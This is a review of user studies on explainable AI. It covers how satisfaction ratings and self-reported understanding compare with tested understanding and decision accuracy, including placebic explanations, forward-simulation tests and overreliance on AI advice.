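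Researchers cannot tell from ratings alone whether people understood an explanation. To find out, they can test participants or check whether people give lower ratings to an explanation that could not have taught them anything.

### Placebic explanations

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no new information. For example, someone might ask to go first in a queue "because I want to be ahead of you". The psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz introduced the idea in 1978. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), the psychologists found that people would accept such reasons when the inconvenience was small, and proposed that people consider a reason's content only if something prompts them to.

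Placebic text, which looks like an explanation but gives no information, serves as a control in studies of AI explanations. People who get a real explanation have more information than people who get none, and they have also seen an apparent effort to explain. Placebic text provides only the apparent effort. If people rate it as highly as a real explanation, the ratings probably reflect the presence of an explanation and not its content.

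Eiband, Buschek and others (2019) tried this with a system that recommended healthy choices. Placebic explanations raised people's trust in the system as much as real ones did. Other results that Shymanski and colleagues cite are mixed. Liu found that placebic explanations raised trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. Nourani and others found that meaningful and meaningless heat maps led to different levels of confidence. A heat map that highlights the wrong part of a photograph may be easier to spot than an empty sentence.

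### Learning when to claim a pension

Shymanski's team compared ratings with test results for both kinds of explanation. Participants chose the age at which people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. People who claim later get larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depends on how long they will live and, for couples, on each spouse's benefits. The researchers took the right answers from an online calculator.

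The researchers recruited 189 US residents through Prolific, a website for finding participants, and split them into three groups of 63. Everyone had 7.5 minutes for ten practice scenarios and saw the best filing ages and their own errors after each answer. One group got nothing else, one also got a placebic explanation, and one also got an informative explanation, which the researchers call "actionable". For a single person with a long life ahead, the placebic text said that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The informative text said that this person should file later because a long lifespan makes larger monthly payments worthwhile.

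Participants then did ten test scenarios without explanations. These involved 18 choices, each with a bonus that fell by a quarter for every year of error. The table gives the average error per choice.

| Group | Practice error (years) | Test error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

On the test, the informative group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = .0025), but its errors were not significantly smaller than those of the group with no explanation (p = .0733). It earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups (p = .0075 and p = .0362). The two measures can differ because errors of four and eight years both earned nothing, so the bonus depended on how often people came close.

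This is good evidence that informative explanations beat empty ones, and weaker evidence that they beat having no explanation. The placebic group did slightly worse than the group with no explanations, so it was easier to beat. The informative group already led the group with no explanations by 0.28 years during practice, and that lead grew only to 0.35 years on the test. Without a test before practice, we can't tell whether participants learned quickly from the first few explanations or this group was a little better from the start. In an earlier study by the same team, using chess puzzles, informative explanations also led to better test results than placebic ones.

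After the test, participants rated nine statements on a seven-point scale, three for each of the outcomes below. The group without explanations rated only the practice. Shymanski and colleagues show the average ratings only in charts, so the first column gives approximate differences derived from their test statistics.

| Rating | Informative minus placebic (points) | p for a difference | p for equivalence |
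|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the AI agent | 0.05 | .843 | .048 |
| Satisfaction with the practice | 0.3 | .451 | .253 |
| Explanatory power | 0.4 | .091 | .416 |

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

None of the three differences is significant, but that doesn't show that people rated the two kinds of explanation equally. A p-value above .05 means that a gap this large could easily arise by chance if there were no real difference. A study that is too small to detect a real difference can also produce one. With six people per group, almost any two explanations would come out "not significantly different".

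To show that two ratings are practically equal, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would matter. Shymanski's team chose half a point. They then tested whether the difference was above −0.5 and whether it was below +0.5, and claimed equivalence only if both tests succeeded. Satisfaction with the agent passed narrowly and would have failed with a bound of 0.45. The other two ratings did not pass. For explanatory power, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to almost one point in favour of the informative explanations.

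The abstract of *Beyond Satisfaction* claims that users rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying. This holds for satisfaction with the agent, but two of the three statements used for that score are about enjoying the agent, and only one mentions its explanations. The other two scores are based on statements about whether the practice prepared people for the test and whether the explanations helped them understand the scenarios. The informative group gave somewhat higher ratings on these. Perhaps people can partly tell when they have learned something if researchers ask about learning instead of enjoyment, but the study is too small to establish this.

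People who got placebic explanations were also no more satisfied with the practice than those who got none (p = .607), contrary to the researchers' prediction.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

Shymanski and colleagues print three example pairs of explanations, and the placebic text is longer in two of them. In the pair for a married couple with short lifespans, the placebic text has 33 words and the other has 19. This may have helped the placebic explanations' ratings, because length alone can make an answer more convincing.

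Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 179 people recruited through Prolific. Participants read a question and a language model's answer, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Some saw a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some saw a short one (24 to 34 words), and some saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The team also varied how sure the model sounded, evenly across the three lengths.

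People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. To check whether the added length helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, the team calculated how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so long explanations raised confidence without making people better at telling which answers were right.

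Instead of p-values, Steyvers and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if there is a difference with how likely they are if there is none. When they compared long and short explanations, the Bayes factor for confidence was 25, which is strong evidence that length raises confidence. For people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, it was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference. This is moderate evidence of no effect, which a non-significant p-value could not have provided.

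The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and the team deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but participants who didn't know the subject would still have to judge the answers by their wording. A study that compares a wordy explanation method with a terse one should therefore make the explanations the same length, or at least include a placebic text as long as the wordier one. But longer explanations don't get better scores on every rating. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), Lage and others found that people were less satisfied with more complex explanations.

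### The best experience was without explanations

Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, showed 60 people, mostly with university degrees, ten forecasts of a consultancy's monthly sales. Twenty people got LIME charts, 20 got SHAP charts and 20 got no explanation. At the end, participants rated their experience of the study from 0 to 5. The average rating was 3.95 without explanations, 3.60 with LIME and 3.05 with SHAP.

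The team did not test these differences for significance. Judging by the published standard deviations, the gap between no explanation and LIME could easily be due to chance. The gap between no explanation and SHAP is harder to attribute to chance (p is about .03 before correcting for multiple comparisons).

The people who saw no explanations rated their experience highest, but said they understood the forecast in only 7 of 200 cases. People shown LIME explanations said the explanation helped them understand the forecast in 86 of 200 cases, and those shown SHAP explanations said so in 82. Saluja and colleagues think that leaving out the explanations made the study simpler and so more pleasant. A developer who relied only on the experience rating would remove the explanations, although 95% of the people who had none said that explanations would make the forecasts easier to trust.

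### Satisfaction as a goal in itself

One reply is that satisfaction needs no further justification. Shymanski and colleagues, citing a review by Lopes and others (2022), describe satisfaction as a very direct measure because explanations are supposed to satisfy users. This seems fair for a film recommender, since little depends on whether people understand why a film was recommended. It is less convincing for a rejected loan application. An applicant who is content with an empty reason may not notice that she has grounds to complain, or that she could change something and apply again.

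Ratings can also help designers find faults, particularly if participants can add comments. People in the sales study wanted labelled axes, bars instead of dots for the SHAP values, and different colours for positive and negative ones. Designers can act on such comments without knowing whether anyone understood the model.

Lopes and others also argued that ratings are more useful when they come from experts, who know more about the subject and the system. This is plausible, because a doctor can compare an explanation with what she knows about the disease, while most people on an online panel can judge only its tone and length. But there is little evidence for it, and Shymanski and colleagues call for more research.

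In a second study by Furby's team, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology gave explanations of skin diagnoses an average causability score of 0.68, while every group of blackjack players gave at least 0.70. The clinicians were rating a different network on a different task, so this doesn't show that experts are stricter. They also all had explanations, so their ratings can't show whether they would have marked down an empty one. Furby and colleagues call 0.68 an average response, but that benchmark comes from the usability scale, and Holzinger and colleagues give none for their causability scale. In Rizzo's survey, half of the banana graders chose heat maps that looked random, despite their expertise. Giving experts placebic explanations would directly test whether they rate empty explanations lower.

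When only a handful of experts give ratings, researchers may learn more from the reasons for a rating than from the average. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, domain experts filled in an adapted causability scale after each round of work with an AI agent, and the researchers used the answers to decide what to ask in follow-up interviews.

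## Self-reports compared with tests of understanding

Someone who agrees that an explanation helps her understand an AI system is reporting on her own understanding, which researchers can check with a test. The review by Rong and others showed that few researchers do.

Forward simulation is a common test in which participants predict what the system will do. It is easy to design badly, because people can often predict a system's output without understanding the system.

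### How to build a forward simulation test

In the training phase, participants see a series of inputs with the system's outputs and explanations, and try to work out how the system decides. In the test phase, they see new inputs without the outputs and predict the output for each. Their score is the share of predictions that match the system's actual outputs.

The lowest baseline is guessing. If a system has two equally common outputs, guessers average 50%, but on a 20-question test about 6% of them would get 14 or more right, and about 0.6% would get 16 or more.

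Beating chance still doesn't show that the explanations helped. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal tried to close four loopholes:

- Participants can score well by common sense alone. Hase and Bansal balanced the test items between ones the system got right and ones it got wrong, so someone who judged every film review perfectly herself would match the system only half the time.
- The explanation can give away the answer. LIME explanations include the system's predicted probability, so anyone who sees one for a test item can read off the output. Hase and Bansal explained only the training items.
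- People learn from examples alone. Hase and Bansal therefore measured how well participants predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- Some explanations cover very few inputs. These would look better than they are if participants could skip the other items, so everyone had to answer every question.

Hase and Bansal tested each person twice, before and after showing the explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that people may do better the second time simply from practice. They put people who saw explanations and people who saw none in separate groups, which avoids this problem but needs many more participants; they recruited 1,150 on Mechanical Turk. They also left out the true labels during training, because participants had to learn to predict the network's answers, not the correct ones.

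Their score for an explanation method is a ratio:

Utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them.

One network in the study told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People who trained without explanations predicted its answers correctly 61.6% of the time, averaged over three sessions. People who trained with Grad-CAM heat maps averaged 82.5%, which gives a utility (the ratio of the two accuracies) of 1.34. The benefit depended heavily on the task, though. On a set of photographs, half of which the network had misclassified, none of the six methods had a utility above 1.

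Colin and colleagues also showed a control group heat maps of whatever stands out in a picture. These maps contain no information about the network, and their utility was 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks. People can trust an empty explanation as much as a real one, or find it as satisfying, but here it did not help them predict anything.

### High ratings without better predictions

In 2020, Hase and Bansal compared test results with ratings in a study of 32 undergraduates. All had taken a course in computer science or statistics, so they were not quite lay people. The study used two classifiers, one that sorted film reviews by sentiment and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It tested five explanation methods: LIME, Anchor, a method that shows a similar example from the training data, a method that shows a series of small edits that would change the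 output, and a composite of the other four. Participants predicted the classifiers' outputs for new inputs and for edited versions of inputs whose explanations they had seen.

LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (p = .014), and the example method raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points (p = .032). These were the only significant results among 20 comparisons, and about one would reach significance by chance if no explanation helped.

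Participants also rated how well the explanations showed the reasons for the system's behaviour, but these ratings did not predict which explanations helped with edited inputs. The composite was among the best rated, but it raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on reviews and 0.3 points on income data. Both figures have margins of error of at least ten points, so the composite may have helped somewhat. The study is too small to prove that ratings are useless, but it gave researchers good reason to stop assuming that they work.

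### Explanations with known errors

Real explanation methods differ in many ways at once, which weakens comparisons between them. LIME and Grad-CAM differ in correctness, but also in colour, detail and complexity. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a classifier whose rule they knew and showing everyone the same kind of heat map, with a controlled amount of error.

Participants saw a wandering line of 200 points. The researchers had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide, somewhere along it. The rest of the line had humps and dips of similar size, so participants couldn't pick out the added one by eye. The heat map coloured the stretch that determined the class but did not show whether it contained a peak or a valley, so the researchers could leave it on the screen during the test without giving away the answer.

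The team recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific and divided them into four groups. One group's heat maps marked the right stretch. For the other groups, the team shifted the coloured region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the right stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

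| Correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues decided that a drop in accuracy of .10, or two more errors in 20, would matter. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, by .146 and .165. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, and the team could rule out a drop as large as .10. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of .148 to a gain of .017. This is unfortunate because real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much in correctness.

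The averages combine people who caught on with people who didn't. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test items right, while many others scored near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the explanations mostly reduced the number of people who caught on, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

Every group had explanations, so we can't tell whether the badly placed heat maps misled people or just failed to help. Because the simulated AI always followed the true rule, the results also don't show how people would cope with a correct explanation of a system that makes mistakes.

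### Claims of understanding at chance accuracy

After the test, participants rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the group whose explanations were 70% correct and 37% of the group whose explanations were 55% correct, although both groups did barely better than guessing.

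Many of these people apparently thought they understood despite some evidence that they didn't. During training, they had learned the AI's answer after each of their 20 predictions, and their groups' average accuracy had stayed near 50% throughout.

The ratings correlated much more strongly with each other than with accuracy on the test. Averaged across the four groups, correlations between the five items ranged from .65 to .83, while no item's correlation with accuracy exceeded .24. Correlations this strong between items imply a Cronbach's alpha of about .9 or higher, which many researchers would take as a sign of a good questionnaire.

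Correlations between self-reports and accuracy were .28 to .43 in the group with fully correct explanations and mostly near zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues conclude that self-reports tracked accuracy only when explanations were fully correct, but they call this analysis exploratory.

At 70% and 55% correctness, a low correlation was almost inevitable. If everyone in a group guessed on a 20-question test, their scores would have a standard deviation of about .11. The actual standard deviations were .131 and .125, so most of the differences in scores within these groups were due to luck, which no self-rating could track. The result at 85% is more informative, because some people in that group did understand, yet their ratings mostly didn't reflect it. But with about 50 people per group, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the highest one, .43, is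 roughly .18 to .63, and the interval for .28 extends down to about zero.

The team also split the group with fully correct explanations into people with at least 16 right answers and people with fewer. Ratings and accuracy correlated weakly to moderately (.21 to .33) in the higher-scoring group, but the correlations ranged from −.15 to .10 in the lower-scoring group. Ratings in the lower-scoring group were therefore almost no help in identifying users who had misunderstood the system, whom a developer would most like to find.

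### Good predictions from people who named the wrong pattern

People can also do well at forward simulation without identifying the right pattern. Of the 51 people in the group with fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 items correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one and two said they had found none. Luck can't explain their high scores, because fewer than one of the 51 would be expected to score that high by guessing.

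Perhaps some participants knew the pattern but couldn't put it into words, since an abstract line is hard to describe. Others may have learned to associate the shape under the coloured region with a class without understanding how the AI decided. A single written answer isn't enough to tell which happened. Baer and colleagues suggest asking people to think aloud or interviewing them afterwards.

The reverse mismatch also occurred at 85% correctness, where nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern predicted fewer than 16 items correctly. Some of them may have understood less than the coding suggests, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer. Across all four groups, another 23 people described only the heat map, not the line beneath it. They may never have worked out what the colours were for.

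A person who scores high on a forward simulation test can predict the system's output on inputs like those in the test. But she may not be able to explain the system to someone else, and her skill at prediction may not carry over to decisions.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

One likely reason that people who are close to guessing believe they understand is the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, and often discover their mistake only when they have to explain how something works.

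*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the mechanisms of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

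Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, and Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, expected the first two to affect people who read SHAP explanations:

- People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen.
- People who can name a system's parts often assume that they know how the parts work together. A SHAP chart makes this mistake easy, because it gives each feature a single number and hides how features interact.
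- It is hard to know what a complete explanation of a mechanism would include, so people don't notice what is missing from theirs.
- Most people rarely have to explain complex things, so they get little practice at noticing gaps.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests another cause. People asked whether they know how a device works may consider whether they know how to use it, which is an easier question, because someone who asks how a phone pairs with a speaker usually wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Likewise, a participant who knows that red cells mean higher risk may agree that she understands how the AI works, when she only understands how to read the chart.

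*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they think the source is an authority. It also suggests that people may count information they could easily look up or get from an AI as their own knowledge.

### Ratings before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues adapted the 2002 procedure to an AI system that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. Participants played private lenders and saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests. Cells were red if their feature values raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it, according to SHAP values. The researchers defined three points on the seven-point scale: at 1, a person can name the features the system uses; at 4, she knows their relative importance; at 7, she knows the effect of each value and how the values interact.

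The team ran the study online with 107 people from Prolific and in moderated video calls with 40 people from a university mailing list. The table shows participants' average ratings of their own understanding.

| Stage | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI decides | 4.61 | 3.95 |
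| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Taking the test did not significantly lower people's ratings in either study, but seeing the results did. After seeing them, 67% of the online participants rated themselves lower than before. Their final average rating was also below the 4.33 they had given before they saw any explanations.

The test had eight questions. Six had five possible answers and two had three, so guessers would average 6/5 + 2/3, or about 1.9 correct answers. The online participants averaged 2.66, and those with a moderator averaged 2.85. Both groups did significantly better than guessing. But an average rating above 4 roughly implies knowing the relative importance of every feature, and both groups were far from that.

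Writing an explanation significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only among those who had a moderator. These participants spent an average of 10.9 minutes on the task, compared with 6.7 minutes for those online. Researchers who use online panels therefore can't rely on a writing task to correct overconfidence.

The study doesn't establish how accurate the final ratings were. Some people may have lowered theirs only because the researchers had just shown them a poor mark. The initial rise from 4.33 to 4.75 is also hard to interpret, because everyone saw the explanations second, when they had spent more time with the system. Still, a study that stopped after people explored the explanations, as most rating studies do, would have reported that the explanations improved understanding.

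### Saliency maps with similar ratings

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, so they probably understood the maps better than most people would. Each participant saw only one kind of map. For each of 12 object classes, they saw three photographs with their maps, estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, and predicted which of six other photographs it would get right.

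| Map | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.98 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.91 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 3.87 | 21.3 points | 40% |

Neither satisfaction nor trust differed significantly between the maps. On the tests, people made significantly better estimates with Grad-CAM than with either of the other maps, and significantly fewer wrong predictions than with LIME. Kares and colleagues conclude that the ratings revealed little about how useful the maps were.

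The satisfaction scores rank the maps in the same order as the tests. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, so this may be a coincidence, but we would also see it if satisfaction were a weak and noisy measure of usefulness. The study gives no evidence that people preferred the less useful maps.

Grad-CAM's advantage may also have come partly from how it looked. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation did not show it at all. The original photograph appeared above every map, but people using LIME or Guided Backpropagation had to combine it with the map in their heads.

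The participants were far too confident. After two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier. But the participants then got 37–40% of their predictions wrong, compared with about 50% if they had guessed.

### Identifying what a game-playing agent wants

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify an AI system's goal from explanations of its decisions. Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by rewarding some outcomes and not others. The team trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as soon as possible. A hundred people from Prolific saw explanations of the agents' decisions,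 picked the goal they thought each agent was pursuing, and said how confident they were. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The last two columns combine the published results for answers marked "confident" or "very confident", and for all other answers.

| Explanation | Correct | Rated understanding (1 to 5) | Correct when confident | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 | 57% | 46% |
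| Chart and text of expected future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 37% | 34% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 28% | 30% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 24% | 22% |

The video helped people most on the test and got the highest rating. The sentence about the next action was rated almost as highly, but people did barely better than guessing with it. They may have been rating how easy it is to understand a sentence saying that Ms. Pacman will move left. The reward chart got the lowest rating but the second-best test result. Most of its advantage came from the agent that tried to lose, because that was the only agent with negative rewards.

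People's confidence somewhat predicted whether their answers were correct for the video, but barely did for the other three explanations. People were confident in 55% of their answers about the next-action sentence, and 72% of those confident answers were wrong. The pattern was similar in Baer's study, where ratings tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. People who understand an explanation may notice that things fit together, but confidence can't reflect understanding when almost nobody understands.

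The ranking of the explanations deserves some caution because Towers had helped develop the video and reward methods in earlier work, and because a question about an agent's long-term goal favours explanations that show its future. These concerns matter less for the comparison between confidence and accuracy.

### When people can judge their own understanding

Self-reports and test results agreed much better in *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku, 2026), a study of recommendations. The 122 participants read recommendations for leisure activities, such as a concert or a cooking workshop. Each came with six sentences about things like price, travel and availability. Only the order of these sentences differed between versions. One version ordered them by what the participant had emphasised in earlier writing. The others used another person's profile, the average profile of the other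 participants, or an order that a language model chose from the participant's own profile.

| Order of sentences based on | Correct answers | Agreed that they understood |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own profile | 86.5% | 63.1% |
| Own profile, order chosen by a language model | 73.0% | 44.3% |
| Another person's profile | 66.0% | 32.8% |
| Average profile | 63.9% | 34.4% |

The two measures give almost the same ranking. An improvement of 13 to 23 points from reordering six short sentences is surprisingly large, so other researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on it. The figures compare versions of the explanation, so they don't show whether the people who felt they understood were the ones who answered correctly.

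The self-reports and test scores most likely agreed because people were judging something they could check. They rated whether they had understood the information in the explanation, and the test covered the same information. A person who can't remember a ticket price knows it, whereas someone with a wrong theory about how an AI assesses loans can answer every question about it without noticing the error. This fits the 2002 finding that people overestimate their knowledge of facts less than their knowledge of mechanisms.

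The order of the questions probably helped as well. Munduku's participants rated their understanding after answering the test questions, so they had just found out how much they remembered. Taking a test first did not lower the average ratings of Chromik's participants, but seeing the results did. People can notice what they have forgotten while taking a test, but they usually need the answers to discover that they have misunderstood.

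The agreement is less informative because the test did not cover the AI system. A participant could remember every detail of the concert, including the ticket price and the travel time, and still not know why the system had recommended it.

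## Preferences compared with the decisions people make

Most people who get advice from an AI system, such as a concert recommendation, have to decide whether to follow it, but may never need to predict what the system will recommend next. An explanation is useful to them if it helps them accept good advice and reject bad advice. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether researchers can identify useful explanations by asking people which ones they prefer, or by having them predict the AI's answers.

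### The same meals in two tasks

The team ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk with the same 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI got 75% of the meals right and explained its answers in two ways:

- Examples: four photographs of other meals that the AI treated as similar
- Ingredient lists: the main ingredients that the AI thought it had recognised

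Everyone who saw explanations got examples for 12 meals and ingredient lists for the other 12, presented as if they came from two different AIs. Either kind of explanation could reveal a mistake. For instance, examples showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and an ingredient list showed that it had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

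In the prediction experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a kind of forward simulation. In the decision experiment, 102 people gave their own answers. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendations, and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Deciding with explanations (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred AI | Examples, 62% | Ingredient lists, 63% |
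| More trusted AI | Examples, 58% | Ingredient lists, 65% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong: examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong: ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's answer preferred examples, while people who had to decide for themselves preferred ingredient lists. Of this second group, 68% also found the lists more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, this group made the right decision more often with examples than with the lists most of them preferred (p = .01).

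### An average that hides the difference

Overall accuracy alone would not have shown this. The AI was right for three quarters of the meals, so overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.74 for examples and 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.73 for ingredient lists.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 78% | 63% | 74% |
| Ingredient lists | 81% | 48% | 73% |
| Accepting every recommendation | 100% | 0% | 75% |

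The last row shows a hypothetical person who accepted every recommendation without looking at the meal. That person would have scored slightly higher than the people who tried to judge it, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps people catch errors. Because the question had only two possible answers, every wrong decision in the middle column is overreliance. The overreliance rates were 37% with examples and 52% with ingredient lists.

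Which explanation does better overall also depends on how often the AI is right. Ingredient lists did 3 points better than examples when the AI was right and 15 points worse when it was wrong. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, examples would have led by 6 points. Ingredient lists would lead once the AI was right more than 83% of the time (0.03p = 0.15(1 − p)). These estimates are rough, because the 3-point advantage could be due to chance and people would probably trust a better AI more.

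*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar pattern with explanations written by language models. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations than when they saw predictions alone, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy did not change meaningfully. The analysis was exploratory and needs replication, but it suggests that averages can still hide overreliance in studies of current systems.

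### How much 65 people can show

The main result of the decision experiment is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the explanation depended on whether the AI was right. Detecting an interaction usually takes a large sample, but only 65 people saw explanations. Each person got three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so the 63% and 48% figures are based on 195 answers each. Judging by the published test statistic, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 4 to 26 points, so the advantage of examples is probably real but could be small.

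The paper's p-value for the interaction is below .0001, but this makes the result look more certain than it is because the calculation treated about 2,000 answers from only 84 people as independent. The same problem affects the finding that explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74% (p = .02), since only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations.

The evidence that preferences differed between the two experiments is stronger than the evidence for a majority preference in either one. In the decision experiment, 63% of 65 people preferred ingredient lists, a barely significant majority. In the prediction experiment, 38% did, and the difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 39 percentage points. It is less clear that the task caused the reversal. People in the prediction experiment saw the true fat content of each meal and had to imagine using the AI to assess meals,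 whereas people in the decision experiment saw the AI's recommendations and had actually used them.

Buçinca and colleagues say they repeated both experiments with an almost identical setup and the main results were again significant. They give no figures, but if the repeat went as they describe, the results are unlikely to be due to chance. The repeat doesn't show what caused the reversal, because the two tasks presumably differed in the same ways as before.

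The paper reports only group averages for the decision experiment, so it's unclear whether the people who preferred ingredient lists were the ones who made more mistakes with them. It also doesn't report separately how accurate the group without explanations was on wrong recommendations. People with no AI were right only 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. People may therefore have scored 48% with ingredient lists because they couldn't judge the meals, rather than because the lists persuaded them to accept bad advice.

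### A prediction test that found no difference

The study is evidence against relying on prediction tests as well as preferences. People predicted the AI's output equally well with both kinds of explanation (64% correct), so a team that had run only this test would have concluded that the choice between them didn't matter. The people who took the test happened to prefer examples, which later helped people make better decisions.

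This prediction test was weak, though. Participants saw the true fat content, so they could have matched the AI on 75% of the meals by ignoring the explanations and always giving the correct answer, but they did worse than that. They also saw an explanation for the meal they were predicting, so the test partly measured whether they could read the AI's answer off the explanation. Hase and Bansal designed their tests to avoid both problems. Nobody knows whether a test like theirs would have found the difference between examples and ingredient lists.

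Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a careful prediction test measures only what people can learn from an explanation when they pay attention, because participants can't do well without studying the explanations. Someone making a decision can glance at the recommendation without reading the explanation, so an explanation could do very well on Hase and Bansal's test and still change no decisions.

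### Effort and thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. People in the prediction experiment rated how demanding it was to understand each AI, from 1 to 5. Ingredient lists averaged 2.94 and examples 2.79, and 61% of people said the lists took more thinking. The paper reports p = .0006 for the difference in ratings, but its F statistic of 7.75 gives a p-value of about .006. The difference is still significant, but it is small, at 0.15 points.

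On this account, people who had to predict the AI couldn't avoid the explanations, so they preferred the less demanding kind. People who were making decisions could accept the recommendation without checking the lists. They may even have thought the AI with the lists was more competent because its explanations took more thought.

The account is plausible, but it lacks evidence for its main step because people in the decision experiment did not rate mental demand. A simpler explanation may be that examples made errors easier to see, whether or not people were avoiding effort. People can see at a glance that a photograph of fries doesn't match a photograph of churros, but with a list they have to compare each word with the picture.

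The team also invited 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred examples, and ten found them easier to understand. These preferences match those of the people who predicted the AI's output, not those of the people who made decisions online. If the true share preferring examples had been 37%, as it was online, eight or more out of 11 would have chosen them only about 2% of the time. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it may be because graduate students have different tastes from Mechanical Turk workers.

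Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people examine them more closely, much as designs that force people to think first do. Baer and colleagues suggest using thinking aloud to find out what people understood, but doing so may change how people use the explanation. The 11 participants also accepted wrong recommendations more often with examples, sometimes because they hadn't noticed that the meals were different. This is the opposite of the online result, but the paper gives no figures for the 11 participants.

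### A biased classifier that people trusted

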